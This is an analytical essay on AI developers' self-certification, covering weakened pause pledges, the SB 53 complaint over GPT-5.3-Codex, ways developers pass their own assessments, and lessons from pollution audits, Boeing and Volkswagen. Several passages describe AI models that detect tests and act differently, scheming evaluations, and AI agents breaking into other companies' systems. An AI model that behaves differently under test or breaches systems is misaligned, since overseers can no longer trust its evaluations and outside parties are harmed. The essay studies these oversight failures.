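The most important promise in a framework is to stop when a model is too dangerous to handle. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. In Version 3, published in February 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise with promises to delay that depend on what competitors are doing.

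Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers answered that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Index recommends that the company restore the old commitment.

The other leading companies have also weakened their commitments. The reviewers criticised OpenAI for letting itself relax its requirements in response to competitors, found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and noted that Meta had backslid too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have created a durable alternative.

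The companies would say that they still support pausing, as long as they do it together. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each said that developers should be able to slow down or stop work on the most advanced models, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that he too would back a pause. These offers, as the institute points out, apply only if several companies in several countries stop at once under terms that everyone can verify, and no company has offered to stop first.

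Whether Anthropic broke its 2023 pledge or revised it depends on the pledge's purpose. Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, which is more honest than quietly ignoring the pledge. But people relied on the pledge because it would bind the company when stopping became expensive, and it gives them little protection if the company can withdraw it at that point.

Anthropic later did more than its new text required. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one, although competitors had not agreed to do the same. The company was evidently still willing to stop without the written promise. Outsiders could not have known this in advance, and they can't tell whether that willingness will last.

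### The first complaint under California's law

OpenAI faced its first public accusation of breaking SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High for cyberattacks.

OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, in models with high cyber risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI broke its framework, which SB 53 forbids.

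OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the system card. It had tested GPT-5.3-Codex using proxy measures of autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group had agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

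Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, did not find the text ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had topped global rankings for completing tasks on its own. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

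OpenAI's reading may be what its staff always intended, but the company treated uncertainty inconsistently. It rated the model High for cyber ability because it could not rule out that level. But it accepted indirect evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy, even though it had no definitive test for that. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber ability, it would have added the safeguards.

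California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the accusation remains publicly unresolved. Most of the facts needed to settle it are in OpenAI's own documents.

### The response to the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack was much more serious, but SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state found the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said it had been a mistake to settle for a narrower law than his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

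In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Future of Life Institute records that the company had earlier opposed the bill. The request may not have been purely about safety, since stricter rules could also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. In early October he served a subpoena demanding more information about its models' security and risks, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A subpoena forces a company to produce evidence that it might prefer to leave out of a system card, but does not establish wrongdoing.

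The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September. The suit relies on California's computer-access law, not SB 53 (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). It seeks no damages, only a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

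Before the law took effect, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argued that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Later events bore this out, since a watchdog group made the accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex and the investigation of OpenAI followed an attack that the victim had already disclosed.

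### The resignation of David Robinson

If enforcement depends on people inside the companies, their willingness to speak matters. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026 that he had resigned after three and a half years.

Robinson wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wants frontier developers to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing models, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Robinson thinks this guarantees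 periodic failures that grow as models become more capable, and he cited the Hugging Face breach as an example.

OpenAI answered that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. Its defenders could add that some faults appear only when many people use a model, so developers would have to learn from releases however well they prepared. That argument works better for a chatbot that gives bad advice than for a model that can break into other companies' systems.

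Robinson's testimony is useful evidence because he saw how the reports were produced, but it is one person's judgement of a large company. His main complaint is about pace and culture, not false statements in the reports, and a system card can be accurate even if staff rushed the work it describes.

His account also fits a finding by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI met more of the White House indicators than any other company, but it missed five, including the one for showing that it empowers its trust and safety teams.

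Other employees may find it harder to speak out. Bot Mutiny cites reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, although nobody has reported a link to Robinson's departure. Of the nine companies in the Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, and their policies scored at or near zero on matters such as standards for investigating a complaint.

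### Has the law improved conduct?

Legal requirements have probably improved developers' safety documents. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. OpenAI released its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex alongside the model, as SB 53 requires, whereas in 2025 it could decline to write one for GPT-4.1. SB 53 also requires companies to publish their reasons for any material change to a framework within 30 days. This partly addresses a complaint from Stelling and colleagues, who found that outsiders often couldn't tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

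There is less evidence that conduct has improved. Eight companies were graded in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Index, which came out before and after SB 53 took effect. Meta's overall grade rose, three companies' grades stayed the same, and four fell. This is weak evidence that the law is ineffective, because the institute added two indicators on other harms to the later edition, only some of the eight companies are subject to SB 53, and the later evidence covers just the law's first five months.

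The law also leaves the most important promises up to the companies. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause. This broke no rule, because California punishes a company for violating its current framework but not for promising less in the next one. There is no good evidence that the law prompted the change. But companies' lawyers now have a reason to prefer wording that is open to interpretation, like OpenAI's clause on autonomy, over a clear commitment that a prosecutor could enforce.

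California could still make its law more demanding. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the law as a first step meant to produce evidence for later policy. Officials have not yet settled basic questions, such as how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports. Singer and colleagues want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure companies tell it enough about serious incidents.

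It is too early to judge Europe, where the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026. The Index's reviewers warned that the European rules will matter only if officials enforce them rigorously instead of treating them as a formality. The American federal government has gone back to asking companies for voluntary commitments. Duball reports that companies have begun work on adopting a new self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump laid out.

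## How can a developer pass its own assessment without being safe?

A developer can pass a dangerous model by writing easy questions, training the model on them, testing it half-heartedly or leaving bad results out of the report. It can also pass one in good faith if its test is too weak or doesn't cover the danger. Critics have documented a lot of weak testing and poor explanation, but very little proven fraud. Even when a developer is honest, though, a regulator learns nothing about a danger that the test omits.

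*Gaming* means deliberately seeking a better result than the model should get, while an honest error comes from a mistake or a limit of the method. Outsiders often can't tell them apart. For example, the developer of the hypothetical model Heron might test it without hacking tools either to get a low score or because time ran out, and the report would look the same in both cases.

### Questions the developer writes itself

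Chinese developers write their own question banks, and the national standard sets a minimum number of questions for each risk but not their difficulty. A developer could ask fifty versions of "Is terrorism good?", which almost any chatbot would answer safely, or fifty requests for terrorist recruitment material disguised as fiction. Both sets meet the minimum, but the 90% pass mark is much easier to reach with the first. A small company may write easy questions because nobody there knows how to write hard ones, not because it is trying to game the assessment.

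A developer can also train its model on the questions it expects. The national standard suggests a version of this as a training method. SAMR and SAC name the training questions separately from the bank that decides whether the model passes, but the clauses on the two banks don't require the developer to keep the questions separate.

A Chinese handbook for companies, *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* ("Compliance Filing Guide for Generative AI Services", 崔, 范, 魏 and colleagues, about January 2026), sets out a five-month schedule. In the first month, before the model exists, the company prepares its data and writes part of the assessment, the questions the model should refuse. It then spends two months training the model and checking its refusals, and two more adding filters to make up for the model's remaining weaknesses.

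A developer can reasonably decide early what a model should refuse, but if it uses the same questions in training and in the final test, a high score may show only that the model has learned those questions. Suppose a model refuses 98% of the questions it trained on and 70% of new ones written by an outsider. The developer can report the 98%, even though the 70% is a better guide to how the model will behave with users.

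Officials have some protection against this. They receive the question bank with the filing, so they can see whether it is too easy. They also ask their own questions, which makes memorised answers less useful to the company, at least on the subjects they ask about. According to 崔 and colleagues, both the provincial and the central regulator test the model, and Guangdong province requires ten unfiltered test accounts alongside ten ordinary review accounts. An official with an unfiltered account can find out whether the model itself refuses or only the filter blocks the answer.

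### Concealed data and ready-made documents

Bit Wise cites L-Squared, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing, who argued that Chinese companies may still train on forbidden data and conceal it from regulators. This is only an allegation, but the motive is plausible because developers struggle to find enough good data, and Alibaba has publicly asked for looser controls on it. Several lawyers also told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data are hard to enforce.

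The standard's checks would probably miss a hidden data source. An assessor samples at least 10% of the developer's records of its data sources, and those records don't include a source the developer never recorded. The hidden material might only be pirated novels, but a false list still makes the model's capabilities harder to judge, because training data is one of the few clues to knowledge that the model's refusals may hide.

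Companies can also pay for help with the paperwork, and an adviser can produce a convincing file without knowing whether the model is safe. NetEase sells compliance services, and 陈承正 (Chen Chengzheng), a lawyer in Fujian province, advertises experience with more than 20 AI compliance and filing projects. Neither example suggests misconduct, and a good adviser may persuade a company to fix real problems.

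A developer can pass its own assessment without being safe because much of the procedure consists of checking documents. For example, to assess how a developer handles updates, the assessor checks for a written strategy and records of new assessments. The simpler algorithm filing relies even more on documents. Guangzhou's official filing guide lists only four main ones, including a signed pledge. Companies fill in official templates, which help small firms and make filings easier to compare, but also make it easier to submit text that would fit almost any model.

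The handbook by 崔 and colleagues lists hollow reports among common mistakes. Some barely address subjects such as bias and emergency response, and others make false statements about data sources. The handbook shows that practitioners recognise the problem, but it names no companies and gives no numbers, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

It also uses the term *false filing* (假备案) for the worst cases, which are passing with false materials or failing to report a major change afterwards. But all its examples of enforcement in 2025 concern services that had not filed properly in the first place. They include a face-swapping app in Zhejiang, 50 websites and 42 apps in Jiangsu, and three Shanghai websites that restored their AI functions after officials had ordered them offline. MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026) describes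 another company that had neither registered its app nor assessed its safety.

These cases don't show that false filings are rare. An official can find an unfiled service by comparing an app store with the list of approved services, but somebody has to compare the documents with what is on the company's computers to expose a false filing. The closest official evidence of sham compliance is still the unused security equipment that police found at filed companies in 2026.

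Local subsidies like Shenzhen's add a financial motive. Shanghai's Xuhui district offers a company up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in total for completing filings or registrations. Hangzhou's scheme is better designed because it bases its reward of up to 500,000 yuan on the company's testing and related costs.

A Chinese law article, *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* ("The Current State and Future Direction of Generative AI Algorithm Filing"), finds that the authorities don't fully perform their filing duties and that the rules are incomplete. It recommends random inspections, credit ratings for companies, and more reliance on companies' pledges. Random inspections would make it risky for a company to submit a report without substance, but relying more on pledges without those inspections would make it easier to do so undetected.

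### A test of a different model

A test result applies to one version of a model. The Chinese standard calls for a new in-house assessment after "important" updates, but neither its definitions nor its clause on updates explains which ones are important, so the developer initially decides whether an update qualifies. Bit Wise found the same omission in the 2024 draft.

According to 崔 and colleagues, a company that fine-tunes another developer's filed model, training it further for its own purposes, must file the result as a new service. The standard has no equally clear rule for a developer that fine-tunes its own model.

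A dishonest developer could file a weak model and later replace it with a stronger one. A dozen small updates, none of which seemed important by itself, could have nearly the same result without any dishonesty. If each update made Heron slightly better at programming, the version on sale after a year might be able to carry out attacks that the filed version could not.

Western developers face the same problem if they test an early version while training continues. Thorough tests take weeks, so a company in a hurry has reason to start before the model is finished. The last rounds of training may add refusals, but they may also add more skill than the developer intended, as happened with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. A developer can limit the problem by stating which version each test used and repeating at least the quickest tests on the final version.

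Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous in a new setting, as Heron did when a customer connected it to hacking software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that testers who assess parts separately can miss dangerous behaviour that comes from combining them.

### Weak elicitation

Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) is the most detailed public critique of Western reports. It covers the test reports for OpenAI's o3, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Stein-Perlman calls the companies' presentation misleading but doesn't accuse them of inventing results. He mainly complains that they did too little to draw out their models' abilities and didn't explain why models with strong scores were still safe.

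A model's score can depend heavily on who tests it. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it, but had earlier scored 0.51 when METR did. Anthropic's newer model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. Changing the tester therefore changed the score ten times as much as changing the model (0.30 against 0.03).

Anthropic said in its report that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's. Stein-Perlman allows that there may be a good reason for the difference, but Anthropic didn't give one. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* also objects to Anthropic's conclusion that Sonnet 3.7 could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The model seemed to get too little help on at least one of the tests, so it might have failed because of the set-up.

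A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The gap can be this large because only one attempt has to succeed. A model that succeeds at a task one time in five, for example, would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

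Which figure is fairer depends on how quickly an attacker can tell that an attempt has worked. A hacker usually knows at once whether an exploit has worked, so nine failures waste little time. Someone trying to grow a virus might need weeks to discover that the instructions were wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed only one attempt on AI research tasks, even though Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten. Google DeepMind's correction made its own model look more capable, which suggests that its original error was honest.

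Weak elicitation pushes assessments towards underestimating the worst case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that most AI risk evaluations lean this way. Outsiders can try many more approaches than a company's limited number of testers. In one large competition, participants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems.

Companies could at least explain why their testing efforts match those of a real attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one framework in which the company promises to use careful prompts, fine-tuning and tools to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities. It gave the framework half marks on this point because the company had not shown that these methods were thorough enough or linked them to what attackers would do.

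Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed as models get better at telling tests from real use.

### Thresholds too vague to cross

In 2025, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It reported four biology tests for o3. o3 scored so well on the first that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy, and the model matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below the danger level, but didn't say what result would have put it above that level.

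OpenAI's conclusion about cyberattacks was just as vague. It said that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles, although its Deep Research model solved 70% of them. OpenAI did not say what percentage would be sufficient, so it could have reached the same conclusion about a model that solved 90%.

Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help users through the key stages of making a weapon. Its published scores came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. The cyber results were more convincing, and Stein-Perlman accepts that they were low enough to suggest safety, but the company didn't state its threshold. An older post, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, criticized Google DeepMind for grading most dangers from 0 to 4 without deciding in advance which grade would matter.

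Anthropic published more thresholds but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones its decision depended on. The change in how it reported results from LAB-Bench, a biology test, is particularly hard to defend. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that its version of the test had become so easy that it could no longer rule out danger. For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the threshold on the same test, without mentioning the earlier warning.

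A company may have an honest reason to avoid setting firm numerical thresholds, since nobody knows what test score would show that a model can help someone build a working weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons* found that automatically marked question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models soon get top scores on such tests.

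One reader who replied to Stein-Perlman defended very high thresholds on similar grounds, arguing that current tests don't require the long-term memory a real project needs, so a model may be much less useful to an attacker than its scores suggest. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of danger, but it also makes the test weak evidence of safety. If a company dismisses high scores because a test is unrealistic, it needs other evidence that the model is safe.

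### Missing numbers and unsupported conclusions

Some developers left important figures out of their reports. Anthropic treated three simulated networks as key indicators of catastrophic cyber risk. Sonnet 3.7 had broken into two of them. For Opus 4, Anthropic reported only "generally higher performance" on all three, then concluded that the model did not have dangerous cyber abilities. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber dangers but published no results.

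Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some details of their assessments secret. The 2025 *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. This can justify withholding the prompts and tools behind a result, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the score.

A report can also mislead by giving results only with safeguards on, which can hide what the model is able to do, or only with them off, which doesn't show whether the safeguards work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies need to publish both sets of results.

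Other conclusions don't follow from the evidence. Anthropic repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which it treated as possibly dangerous, but a model can be weaker than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. Anthropic had better evidence from the trial of planning a biological attack, where Sonnet 4 stayed well below the company's threshold. Stein-Perlman calls the thresholds for that trial absurd, so the disagreement is about where they should be set.

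Within a few months, the companies had changed their position. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. This fits both the criticism that the earlier reports were too confident and OpenAI's account that its models were close to the threshold, which newer models then crossed. Epoch AI judged that Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter protections to Opus 4 despite the uncertainty.

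More disclosure would help outsiders spot such problems, but a full report can still describe a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to present test results, warns that developers may use a high completeness score as evidence of quality, even though the score measures only how well they documented the test.

Errors can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports criticism of tests for whether a model is "scheming", or secretly working against its developers. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most papers on the subject "skip basic scientific rigor" and rely on selected results. False alarms can delay a useful model, and staff who see too many of them may start to ignore real ones.

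### How much each fault matters

A worked example helps to compare these faults. All the figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rates.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a certain dangerous capability, and that an honestly run test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The test then passes 20 dangerous models and 855 harmless ones. A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2.3% (20 of 875), so it is valuable evidence that the model lacks the capability.

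Now suppose developers report half of all positive results as passes. Another 40 dangerous models and about 22 harmless ones then pass, and the share of passing models that are dangerous rises to about 6.4%. The table also includes two faults that involve no dishonesty, and a test that doesn't measure the capability.

| What happens | Dangerous models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
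|---|---|---|---|
| Honest test that covers the capability | 20 | 875 | 2.3% |
| Developers retest every flagged model once and accept a pass | 36 | 934 | 3.9% |
| Developers report half of all positive results as passes | 60 | 938 | 6.4% |
| Weak elicitation: the test catches 40% instead of 80% | 60 | 915 | 6.6% |
| The test omits the capability | As common as among all models | Any number | 10% |

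Retesting only the models that raise an alarm gives each dangerous model among them a second chance to pass. A developer could still sincerely believe that the first alarm was a mistake, since over a third of the alarms in this example are false (45 out of 125). The calculation assumes that the results of the test and retest are independent. A fairer rule would retest some of the passes too, or combine both results.

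Weak elicitation does slightly more damage here than hiding half the positive results, so a careless but truthful company can mislead a regulator about as badly as one that often lies.

Leaving the capability out of the test is worse than either. If a test measures only rudeness, and rude models are no more likely than polite ones to be good at hacking, a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being good at hacking. Dishonesty alone would make a pass this uninformative only if developers reported every positive result as a pass. Honest developers and incorruptible inspectors couldn't lower the figure, because they would have no hacking result to report or check.

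Lying about a danger the assessment covers could do more harm than leaving a danger out, if the covered danger is common and the omitted one is rare. The two faults can also combine, since a developer that suspects a problem may prefer a list of risks that omits it.

A subpoena or a whistleblower can expose hidden test results, because they leave traces such as log files, emails and engineers' memories. But if nobody ever tested Heron on industrial software, its developer can truthfully tell an investigator that it has no evidence of danger.

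## What has self-certification achieved in other industries?

Self-certification has a mixed record outside AI. Companies' self-reports were most reliable when outsiders checked a random share of them and a false report could cost someone money. In an Indian trial, a reform along these lines cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. An American chemical industry programme without outside checks or penalties did not measurably improve emissions. Self-certification failed badly at Boeing and Volkswagen, where the companies withheld information that regulators needed. AI developers face some of the same temptations, but regulators of factories, planes and cars had a better idea of what to measure than AI regulators do.

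### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so the auditor had a reason to please it.

The rules already had safeguards that seemed strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report. But factories reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

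Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
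- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also arranged back-checks at some of the plants under the old system, which showed that the usual audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that only 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59% were. Most of the auditors' readings were suspiciously close to the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

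| Result late in the second year | Usual audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checkers' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

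The effect on pollution was smaller. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants put less into the water. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and limiting their influence roughly halves it. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues think this pattern arose because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. It did use those penalties, cutting off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial.

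The trial introduced the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution did jump just when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers think the changes depend on one another. For example, back-checks would do less if factories could still choose a lenient auditor.

### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

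In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion turned against the whole chemical industry, and in 1989 its American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

Like today's frontier safety frameworks, the codes let each company set its own targets. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and the chief executive signed the report. No outsider had to verify the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

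King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities had reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), weighted them by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

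Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some calculations more slowly. Meanwhile, the industry's total emissions fell by nearly half. A member could truthfully have reported falling emissions and presented them as a success for the programme, although non-members were improving at least as fast.

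This was not a randomised trial, and members may have differed from non-members in ways the data missed. For example, if members had reported their emissions more carefully at the start, they would have looked dirtier than they were. The finding that members improved more slowly disappeared when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. The study is good evidence against a large benefit, but only weak evidence that the programme did harm. It also measured routine emissions, not accidents like the one in Bhopal.

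King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body, which another researcher had judged highly successful. The institute was backed by a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice sent the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission ordered a shutdown in one case.

The chemical industry later moved in the same direction. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, one of the study's researchers concludes that effective programmes combine outside pressure with impartial evaluation, often by third parties.

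### Leniency for companies that report themselves

A company that investigates itself may create evidence that others can use against it. The brewer Coors found in its own review that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Colorado then sought more than $1 million in fines, although its officials would not have known about the problem without the review. Other companies could reasonably conclude that it was safer not to investigate themselves.

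Under its 1995 Audit Policy, the EPA waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds the violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent another. The company may still have to pay back what it gained by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused, or could have caused, serious harm. Toffel and Short report in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (2007) that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

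Most of the violations that companies disclosed seem to have been minor. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared violations that companies reported themselves with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations and 17% of those the EPA found. In one batch of 600 self-reported violations, 511 came from a single telephone company that had not told local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

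A regulator who judged the policy by the number of disclosures would have greatly overestimated what it uncovered. But these figures don't prove that companies were hiding serious violations. The policy offers no leniency for serious harm, so companies had little reason to use it for their worst problems.

Self-policing did work for some companies. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) found that facilities that committed to it went on to have fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, but only if they already had clean compliance records. Regulators also inspected those facilities less often afterwards, which left more time for others. In the 2011 version of the study, Toffel and Short concluded that companies that disclosed violations had improved enough to justify the lighter scrutiny.

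Their explanation is that a disclosure tells a regulator something only if its consequences would deter a careless or dishonest competitor from making it. Admitting a violation has consequences for a company, while signing a code of conduct has almost none. A related study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), found that companies with poor records were less likely to keep their promises to police themselves, and concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement by deterrence.

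Researchers disagree about whether inspections make companies more willing to disclose violations. Earlier work by Short and Toffel found more disclosures from recently inspected facilities. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that had disclosed violations with 551 that regulators had caught, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure.

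### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pollution causes harm every day, so researchers can measure whether a rule reduces that harm. Aviation is a closer comparison for catastrophic risk, because a certification process can look successful until a plane crashes.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new American aircraft, but it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the planes crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

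Boeing had evidence of the danger years earlier. According to the House transportation committee's final report in 2020, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure in this role.

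Boeing then made MCAS more powerful late in the plane's development. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the company sent the FAA no certification documents detailing the change. Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. The Chinese and Western AI regimes risk the same failure when a developer assesses one version of a model and sells another.

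The test had therefore revealed the danger, but the check failed because nobody reported the result. After the first crash, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The second failure was that it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and another one crashed three months later.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

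American law requires carmakers to show that new models meet pollution limits, and regulators rely largely on the manufacturers' own laboratory tests. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected these tests from signals such as the steering wheel's position. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road. In September 2015, the EPA said in a notice of violation that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

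Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the problem by using portable instruments to measure three diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while the third car, a BMW, mostly met it. Even an honest repeat of Volkswagen's own laboratory test would have given another clean result.

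The researchers published their findings in May 2014, but Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that did little good. Volkswagen admitted the cheating more than a year later, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to American criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

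The check on Volkswagen failed one step earlier than the check on Boeing, because the official test could not reveal the pollution. Volkswagen's engineers had programmed the cars to behave differently when they detected a test. An AI model may learn to do the same in training without its developer's knowledge, so an honest developer can submit a misleading result.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

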